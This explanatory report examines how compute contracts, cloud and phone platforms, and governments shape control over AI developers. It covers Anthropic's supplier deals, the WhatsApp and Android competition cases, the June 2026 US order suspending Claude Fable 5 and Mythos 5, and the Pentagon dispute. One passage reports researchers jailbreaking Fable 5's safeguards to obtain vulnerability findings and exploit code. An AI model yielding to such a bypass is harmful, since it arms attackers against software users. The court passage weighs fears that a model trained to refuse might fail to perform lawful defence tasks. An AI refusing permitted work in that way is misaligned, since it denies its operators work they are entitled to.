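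An exclusive supplier has leverage from the first day, because the customer cannot legally buy elsewhere, even at a better price. A customer with only a minimum purchase commitment can add suppliers, and developers have done so. In April 2026 Anthropic called Amazon its primary provider for training and critical work, but its minimum commitment to Google is now larger and covers a shorter period.

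### The right to leave

The SpaceX contract works very differently. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), set the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and allowed either party to end the agreements on 90 days' notice. After several amendments, the price will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither party can now give notice until the agreements' initial periods end, one in January 2027 and the other in March 2027. After that, the firm commitment at any time is only about three months' fees, or $9.3 billion, compared with the $120.5 billion maximum reported in headlines.

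SpaceX and Anthropic have an equal right to leave, but SpaceX has more power while chips are scarce because it could soon find another tenant, whereas Anthropic would struggle to replace a supply that includes every chip in Colossus 1. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also owns a competing chatbot and has called Claude, Anthropic's model, "misanthropic and evil". In a post cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), he wrote that SpaceX had requested the short term. In November he said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) found no report that either side had given notice.

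If chips became plentiful, the advantage would pass to Anthropic, which reportedly provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX is also exposed to Google. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google rents SpaceX compute for $920 million a month and can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027.

### What a supplier can see

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their clouds, so they know a good deal about its prices and commercial terms. All three also sell their own AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that such ties could "adversely affect our access to compute". Anthropic adds that what the cloud companies learn could influence how they allocate chips and how hard they sell its products.

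A cloud company could use this advantage at any time without breaching a contract, giving notice or holding a vote. It could, for instance, price its own model just below Anthropic's, and Anthropic would find it hard to prove that the company had used what it knows. However, companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic does not allege that any supplier has misused its knowledge.

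### Money that goes round in a circle

Critics call these deals circular because the same companies invest money in a developer and then get money back from it. For example, a cloud company might buy $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer might spend $8 billion of that renting the cloud company's chips, which cost the cloud company $5 billion to supply.

| After each step | Cloud company's cash | Developer's cash |
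|---|---|---|
| Cloud company buys shares | −$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Developer rents chips | −$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| Cloud company pays its own costs | −$7 billion | +$2 billion |

The developer did use the chips, and it may have a valuable model as a result. But the cloud company itself funded the $8 billion of revenue it reports, and investors may mistake this for outside demand. If the developer fails, the cloud company also loses both a customer and the value of its shares.

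Anthropic's early funding roughly fits this pattern. Amazon and Google together agreed to invest $6 billion in 2023, and Muppidi and Huang, in *Future in motion*, report that Anthropic spent much of it on the two companies' clouds. In November 2026 seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares in Anthropic. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought the rest.

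The criticism fits Anthropic less well today. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $17.0 billion in revenue and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, equal to 93% of all the capital it had ever raised, so investors' money cannot have paid for much of its compute. The Broadcom notes are closer to being circular, since Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent that Anthropic owes to Broadcom.

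### Do suppliers control developers?

In a compute shortage, investment and long contracts come close to giving one company control over another. According to Muppidi and Huang, Anthropic ran short of compute as its coding tool became popular, and had to limit free use and raise some prices. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought about $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which usually cost more. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that these purchases turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

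Anthropic has responded by adding suppliers. It has signed dozens of contracts, including some with former cryptocurrency miners, and it spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and hires partners to provide the buildings and power. This reduces its dependence on any one cloud company, but not in proportion to the number of contracts. Anthropic says moving work between providers would be "costly, time-consuming". Broadcom's leases also supply Google's TPUs, so these leases and the Google minimum together tie about $282 billion of commitments to Google's chip designs or cloud.

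Large orders also give the customer power. Anthropic's contract with Amazon equals about 19% of the order backlog at Amazon's cloud division. Oracle is more exposed to OpenAI, which agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025, when Oracle's entire backlog was $455 billion. A supplier that has borrowed to build for one customer cannot easily let that customer fail, so it may accept lower or later payments. To win OpenAI's business, AMD gave it the right in October 2025 to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips and other targets were met.

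A developer's power as a debtor is limited because suppliers can ask for a financially stronger company to back it. According to The Information, Broadcom would finance production of OpenAI's chips only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of them. This would make Microsoft important to a project that might otherwise have reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft.

Amazon supplies Anthropic, lends to it and holds shares in it, a combination that can, in exceptional cases, amount to control under European merger law. Yet Anthropic could still commit more money to Google, Amazon's rival, which suggests that Amazon lacks decisive influence over Anthropic's strategy. Amazon does seem able to make some of Anthropic's choices very expensive, and most of these contracts are better described as giving the supplier that power than as giving it control over the company.

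### What competition authorities found

In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and drew on information the FTC had ordered the companies to provide. The staff found that the cloud companies had gained equity and rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to consultation, some control, and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud.

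The staff saw three possible harms to competition. The deals could affect other companies' access to compute and skilled engineers, make it costlier for developers to change provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that rivals lacked. The staff did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

Two months later, the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It accepted that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but found that this influence had not grown into control of OpenAI's commercial policy. Since then, contracts have changed more than the law. OpenAI is no longer bound by the exclusivity that worried the FTC's staff, but leaving has become more expensive as the contracts' minimum commitments have grown. Anthropic has warned about switching costs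 and about suppliers knowing its prices, which match two of the staff's three concerns. It also expects that its cloud partnerships could attract further antitrust scrutiny.

### Would a bust spread control or concentrate it?

The current pace of spending on chips and data centres makes sense only if customers eventually pay for the results. If revenue is lower than expected, many of these contracts will become hard to fulfil at the same time.

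The argument that control over compute would spread depends on chips becoming cheap. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use. After the crash, bandwidth became cheap, and new internet companies benefited. A similar glut of AI chips would let universities, small developers and poorer countries rent compute that they cannot afford now. The benefit would probably not last as long, because fibre stays useful for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years.

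The same crash also left the networks with fewer owners, because the surviving companies bought failed ones at a discount. In AI, the likely buyers are the hyperscalers, which have other profitable businesses. The neoclouds look weakest, since many rely on debt and a handful of customers. Anthropic could hold out for some time. Its cash at the end of September plus the proceeds of its share sales came to about $250 billion before fees, more than three times what it must pay for compute and other commitments in the following year.

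A developer that ran out of money could lose the protection its voting rules now give it. When an insolvent company reorganises, creditors often receive new shares in exchange for what it owes them. Cloud companies and chip suppliers would be among the largest creditors, so they could gain the votes that their present shares lack. A bust would therefore probably concentrate ownership while making compute cheaper to use, at least until the surviving owners stopped adding chips and the surplus was used up.

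## How do cloud and consumer platforms shape who can use AI?

A developer with chips and money still has to reach customers, often through another company's platform. If the platform's owner also sells a competing AI product, it can decide how easily customers find the developer's product, what they pay for it and whether they can get it at all.

### How a platform gains power

Switching costs are what a customer loses by changing supplier. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a company that has adapted its data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one provider. If moving would cost that company $1 million and a rival would save it $200,000 a year, the move would take five years to pay for itself, so the company might well stay with its more expensive provider.

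Default placement influences people who never compare products. When Meta added Meta AI to WhatsApp in Turkey in October 2025, it gave the assistant its own icon and a place in the search bar. According to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*, the Board noted that users could not remove the icon.

Bundling means selling several products together. A business that gets an AI assistant with its office software will treat the assistant as free when it considers a rival's price, even if the price of the bundle covers the assistant.

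Platform companies also use data from their users to improve their products. A search company can use people's queries and the results they choose to improve its search engine, which attracts more users. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share search data that only Google can collect at scale (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Providers of AI chatbots that offer search can also receive the data, starting in January 2027.

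A platform that bills customers receives their payments before the developer does. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's customers owed it $909 million, and Reuters reports that cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of that amount. Anthropic warned that disputes or delays could hurt its cash flow.

Marciniak argues that such power can become "private governance", in which a company's terms work like rules that the people affected cannot negotiate. He sees the greatest risk where a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. By this test, a company's size alone does not determine whether it is a problem.

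### Why a platform might shut out a rival

Foreclosure happens when a company that owns a bottleneck uses it to keep rivals from competing with its product. The company can refuse access, charge too much for it, or give rivals a worse version.

Whether a cloud company profits from removing a rival's AI model from its platform, a form of foreclosure, depends on how many customers would leave. Suppose the company keeps $16 of every $100 that a customer spends on the rival's model, and makes another $30 of profit from the same customer's other purchases. If it removes the rival's model, customers who stay use the company's own model, which earns it $50 instead of $16. Its profit from each customer who stays rises from $46 to $80, and it earns nothing from those who leave. Removal is therefore profitable only if more than 57.5% stay (46 ÷ 80). High switching costs make that more likely, which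 gives the company a stronger incentive to exclude the rival.

### Selling a competitor's model

Anthropic's sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft show how quickly a developer can come to depend on platforms that compete with it. These sales, which customers pay for through their existing cloud accounts, grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. They made up 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

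In 2025 these sales came to about $2.16 billion, and Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid back about $351 million of that, or 16 cents per dollar, in distribution fees.

The fee may have risen since then. Anthropic's payments to all its channel partners, which include the cloud companies, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Revenue was growing and reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter, so the half-year total was below $23.2 billion, and the 48% sold through clouds was below $11.1 billion. If the whole $2.7 billion went to the cloud companies, they kept at least 24 cents per dollar of those sales, but some of it may have gone to other partners.

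Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not directly comparable because the two developers count cloud sales differently. When a customer spends a dollar through a cloud partner, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and the partner's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. The method makes little difference to how much Anthropic appears to depend on the clouds, because cloud sales would still have made up about 43% of its 2025 revenue if it had subtracted the partners' fees.

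This doesn't mean that the cloud companies control 48% of Anthropic's business, because Anthropic sets the prices, has its own contracts with these customers, and also sells directly. If one cloud company dropped Claude, customers could buy it from another or from Anthropic. The company that dropped it would lose its fee and perhaps the customer, and would hurt a business that rents its chips. Amazon and Google would also reduce the value of their shares in Anthropic.

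A cloud company is more likely to quietly favour its own model, which Anthropic's filing warns about, than to remove competitors' models outright. It could list its own model first or reward sales staff for selling it.

### What authorities have found about the clouds

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. In June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure should count as gatekeepers, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds. The Commission's reasons include lock-in and high switching costs, and it also found that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*,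 2026).

That finding supports two opposite conclusions. A cloud company with popular AI models can draw customers into a system they then struggle to leave. But if customers choose a cloud partly for its selection of models, the company would lose business by removing a rival's popular model.

AWS has about 30% of the European cloud market and Azure about 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Those two shares alone add about 1,525 to the European market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. That is more than the 1,410 Akimitsu calculated for the entire worldwide cloud market. AWS argues that the European market is competitive and that the EU's Data Act already covers switching between providers. Microsoft points to Google's significant share.

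In early December 2026 the Commission had not made a final decision on whether to designate the two services. According to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*, designation would give Amazon and Microsoft six months to comply with duties that include working with rivals' products and limiting lock-in and self-preferencing. The Commission is also investigating whether the DMA's existing duties work well for cloud services, which suggests that designation alone may not solve the problem.

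Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has moved more slowly on cloud. In July 2025 it ended a long market investigation and concluded that competition was not working well. DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reported that AWS and Microsoft would face further inquiries. By October 2026 the CMA had still not opened a formal inquiry into cloud, but it had persuaded both companies to make changes. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* reports that they stopped charging departing customers to transfer their data and began connecting their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA said barriers to switching remained.

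The CMA has gone further on office software, proposing in October 2026 to give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on how the company does business. About 20 million people in Britain use the software each month. The CMA wants to know whether other AI providers can compete fairly with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft says Copilot is open and customers can use it alongside competing services. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

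### Assistants inside phones and search

The company that makes a phone's operating system decides what an AI assistant can do on it. About 60% of mobile users in Europe use Google's Android. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that assistants need, such as waking to a spoken phrase, reading the screen and carrying out tasks in other apps. Google reserves many of them almost entirely for its own assistant, Gemini. Users can install a rival assistant but cannot wake it by voice in the same way, so the rival offers a poorer service even if its model is better.

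In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open all 11 features free of charge. Google has until August 2027 to make most of the changes, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Phone makers may still choose default apps and charge for that position. A developer with enough money could therefore buy the default position, leaving smaller developers with equal technical access but a less visible place on the phone.

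Google objects that the order could weaken privacy and security protections. Apple has made the same argument against the DMA, which is meant to widen choice, and will not offer its new Siri AI on iPhones in the EU when it launches iOS 27. According to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026), Apple says the DMA would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". The Commission replies that Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and asked for a blanket exemption.

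An assistant that can read a screen and operate apps poses a serious security risk, so the Commission lets Google restrict five sensitive features to assistants that pass a certification. But Google helps to run that certification, and Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this gives Google back discretion that the Commission's draft had taken away. The Commission has tried to limit that discretion by giving independent certifiers a role and setting a four-week deadline for each assessment.

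People can get AI answers in search without choosing an assistant. Google's AI Overviews, generated answers shown above the ordinary results, appear in 62% of US searches, according to the Russian-language article *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). These answers draw on other people's websites, and in June 2026 the CMA required Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features.

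### The WhatsApp case

The clearest example of alleged foreclosure so far comes from messaging. ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia used to answer users inside WhatsApp, through an interface that Meta provides for businesses. In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on general-purpose assistants from other companies, which took full effect on 15 January 2026. The ban removed assistants that competed with Meta AI but left most other uses of AI alone, so a shop could still use another company's AI model to answer its customers.

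In March 2026 Meta readmitted the rivals for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that rivals could not afford it.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, and gave its reasons in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission had last imposed interim measures in 2019. Ribera, its competition chief, feared that the market might "tip" before the Commission reached a final decision, meaning that one product might gain a lead that rivals could no longer overcome. Competition authorities in Italy and Turkey also imposed interim measures.

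Meta said it would appeal. It called the order overreach that lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. In its full decision, summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's argument that rivals did not need WhatsApp. That argument seems stronger for ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users of its own, than for a start-up that reaches most of its users through WhatsApp.

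### Agents that act through users' accounts

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in 2026, are personal agents, which carry out tasks through their users' accounts. These agents give the companies that run them a new kind of influence. If someone asks an agent to order dinner, the agent may pick the delivery service and the restaurant. Restaurants may then depend on the company running the agent for customers, much as websites depend on a search engine for visitors.

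The agent in turn depends on other companies. It can act on a phone through screen automation, operating apps in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. Google currently reserves this for its own services on Android, but the Commission's order will open it to others. The agent can also use functions that an app offers to assistants, but the app's developer can choose which tasks to allow. An email company or a supermarket could therefore refuse a particular agent even if the phone's maker had allowed it.

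Switching agents may also become harder than switching chatbots. The user would need to reconnect accounts, grant permissions again and teach the new agent their habits, such as what they usually order.

### How large are the assistants' shares?

Two recent estimates of the consumer market differ widely, though both use data from the analytics firm Similarweb. One, reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026), counts browser visits to seven assistants' websites. The other, by the marketing agency Graphite, also includes mobile apps but covers six assistants.

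| Assistant | Browser visits, October 2025 | Browser visits, September 2026 | Web and app visits, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71.8% | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini | 13.6% | 25.0% | 5% |
| Claude | 2.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | about 4% | 3.4% | 4% |
| Grok | about 3% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot | about 2% | 1.5% | not counted |
| Perplexity | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports 61.35 billion web and app sessions for ChatGPT in September, while Similarweb counted only 5.9 billion browser visits. Most of the difference is app use. If the two counts define a visit in roughly the same way, about 90% of ChatGPT's use is in its apps.

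Neither estimate measures how many people use each assistant or how much work they do with it. A visit can last a few seconds or several hours, as Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* points out. The browser figures also omit assistants built into other products, so they understate the use of Copilot, which runs inside Windows and Office. Graphite's count probably also misses some use of Gemini, because people can reach it through Android itself. Neither estimate covers use by businesses that connect their own software to a model, which accounts for a large part of Claude's use.

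### Does any company dominate?

The consumer market is highly concentrated. Its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration, is about 3,900 by browser visits and 6,700 with apps included, above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Even so, there is evidence that the leaders' positions are not secure.

Constantin (2026), in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, reports Similarweb's view that the market is growing and fragmenting at the same time. ChatGPT's share of browser visits fell by 15 percentage points in eleven months, although its own traffic held up, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell from about 5,400. Claude's share quadrupled even though Anthropic has no phone, search engine or messaging app, while Copilot's fell despite Microsoft promoting it through some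 of the world's most widely used software.

Gemini's rise is harder to interpret because the shift away from ChatGPT may reflect both competition on quality and platform power. Gemini's share nearly doubled after Google released a better model in late 2025, but Infobae also credits distribution through Google's other products. The trend partly reversed between April and September, when ChatGPT's share of browser visits recovered from 53.7% to 56.4% and Gemini's slipped from 26.7% to 25.0%.

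The competition cases are consistent with this mixed evidence. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission provisionally found that Meta dominates messaging, and it did not need to find that Meta AI dominates any market. The Android and Microsoft cases likewise rest on a company's strong position in an older market. The authorities are trying to stop companies from using such positions to gain an advantage in AI while the AI market is still open.

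Businesses can protect themselves by using several models, but many seem unready to switch. In a survey of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Zapier sells tools for automating work across different software, so it benefits from this worry. ITPro also quotes a technology executive who said teams prepared for any vendor to disappear "barely noticed" when Anthropic switched off its top models in summer 2026.

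A business that changes models easily may still depend on one platform. If it replaces Claude with another developer's model within Amazon's marketplace, Anthropic loses a customer but Amazon does not.

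## Do companies or governments have the last word?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two most capable models, and the company responded by disabling both for everyone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could no longer offer Fable 5, the more widely available of the two, through their clouds.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations to defend their own systems, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering.

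Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and that officials sent him to the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials too. Amazon has no votes at Anthropic, but its warning affected the company more that week than a shareholder vote could have.

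An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by Business Standard, Anthropic now needed a licence to make either model available abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The letter gave no reason. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order covered its own foreign employees. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

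A product available to hundreds of millions of people disappeared in under five hours only because control over it had changed. The models were as capable at 10 p.m. as at 5 p.m., and a capability test would have given the same score.

### Was the order lawful, and was the danger real?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a single company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions behind the letter. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence use by people from certain countries, including China and Russia, so it is a poor fit for an order covering the whole world. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

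Under American rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone using Fable 5 receives only answers to their questions, not its weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce would probably reply that a rival could use huge numbers of answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because compiled software can also be turned back into source code with enough effort, yet the rules exclude it from deemed exports. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

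The public technical evidence also looks thin. Anthropic reran the task on other models, and all of those it names could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

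Officials were worried about more than this one jailbreak. One told Axios that other models did not meet the bar set by Mythos, so a weakness in Fable's safeguards might matter more than the same weakness elsewhere. Officials' trust in Anthropic was already low. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The model behind the safeguards can therefore be dangerous even if the reported jailbreak is weak evidence of harm. The government has not published evidence that would show how close this jailbreak came to unlocking the model's dangerous abilities.

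Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The company did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Critics answered that Anthropic had brought this on itself. A security researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) pointed out that the company had spent months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release.

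### How access came back

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government had thus changed what users could do with Fable 5, although Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model.

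Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, and a "significant compute allocation" for official testing and research. Existing policy required none of this. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release (Associated Press, 2026).

A single letter to one company had made a voluntary system much harder for other developers to refuse. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, after a request from the administration, first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. One person described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

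### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon was about what a government may do when a supplier sets rules for it. Defence and intelligence agencies already used Claude, and a 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

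On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later held it against the government that these threats contradicted each other, since they treated Claude as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, and the Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

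Two courts reached opposite results. The table draws on *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review).

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
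| Conduct covered | sabotage or subversion | also "otherwise manipulate" |
| Why the government acted | to punish criticism | because of a contract dispute |
| Result | designation and wider ban unlawful | exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work upheld, 2–1 |

The different wording explains much of the split, but the judges also focused on different facts. The California court found that Anthropic had no back door into the Pentagon's copy of Claude, could not see how the military used it, and could enforce its terms only through the contract. The appeals court focused on training, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks and the refusal stays in the model after delivery. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might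 "fail to engage". On this view, Anthropic could set rules for its customer by changing what the model would do. An analyst might find that kind of control by testing the model, but not by reading the contract.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. In Thayer's view, a company may turn down the government's business, but the military cannot base its plans on a critical supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Judge Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, objected that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being branded a security threat. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may buy from someone else, but they disagree about whether it may also stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

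On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

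### Export controls on chips

Before its letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department had long sent similar confidential letters to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that it does so fairly regularly.

Export controls give the US government power over the supply of AI chips, even though it doesn't own the companies that make them. Nvidia and AMD are American, so the government can forbid their sales. It also claims authority over some foreign-made chips if their production relied on American technology, which lets it stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer. Chinese companies have a small share of the world's compute partly because of these controls.

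Buyers can evade the control by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries, and it can provoke retaliation, such as China's ban on gallium exports. The control also changes between administrations. A Biden administration rule would have capped chip exports country by country and created a control category for model weights. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation, and thirteen months later imposed a far broader restriction on two models.

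Chip controls work slowly because chips already delivered keep running, whereas a developer can withdraw a model hosted on its own servers in an evening. Tech Policy Press suggests that access to such a model may be harder to regulate than goods or software. The June order suggests that this depends on whose access the government wants to cut off. Cutting off everyone took one letter to one company, but cutting off only foreigners was so impractical that Anthropic didn't attempt it. The order also had no effect on Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7.

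### How companies influence governments

Companies must disclose some of what they spend on politics. In federal lobbying reports for 2024, Meta declared about $24 million and OpenAI $1.76 million, nearly seven times OpenAI's 2023 total. Campaign contributions can be much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two groups want different laws, so some of the industry's money works against the rest. Readers also cannot tell from these sums which votes would have gone differently without the money.

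Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had just supported SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that start-ups were among the company's most important customers.

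The accusation has some economic logic. If a safety rule cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its late-2026 rate, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million. Exempting small companies removes most of this advantage for large ones, so Amodei's reply is a good one for SB 53, but it would not cover a licensing system that applied to everyone.

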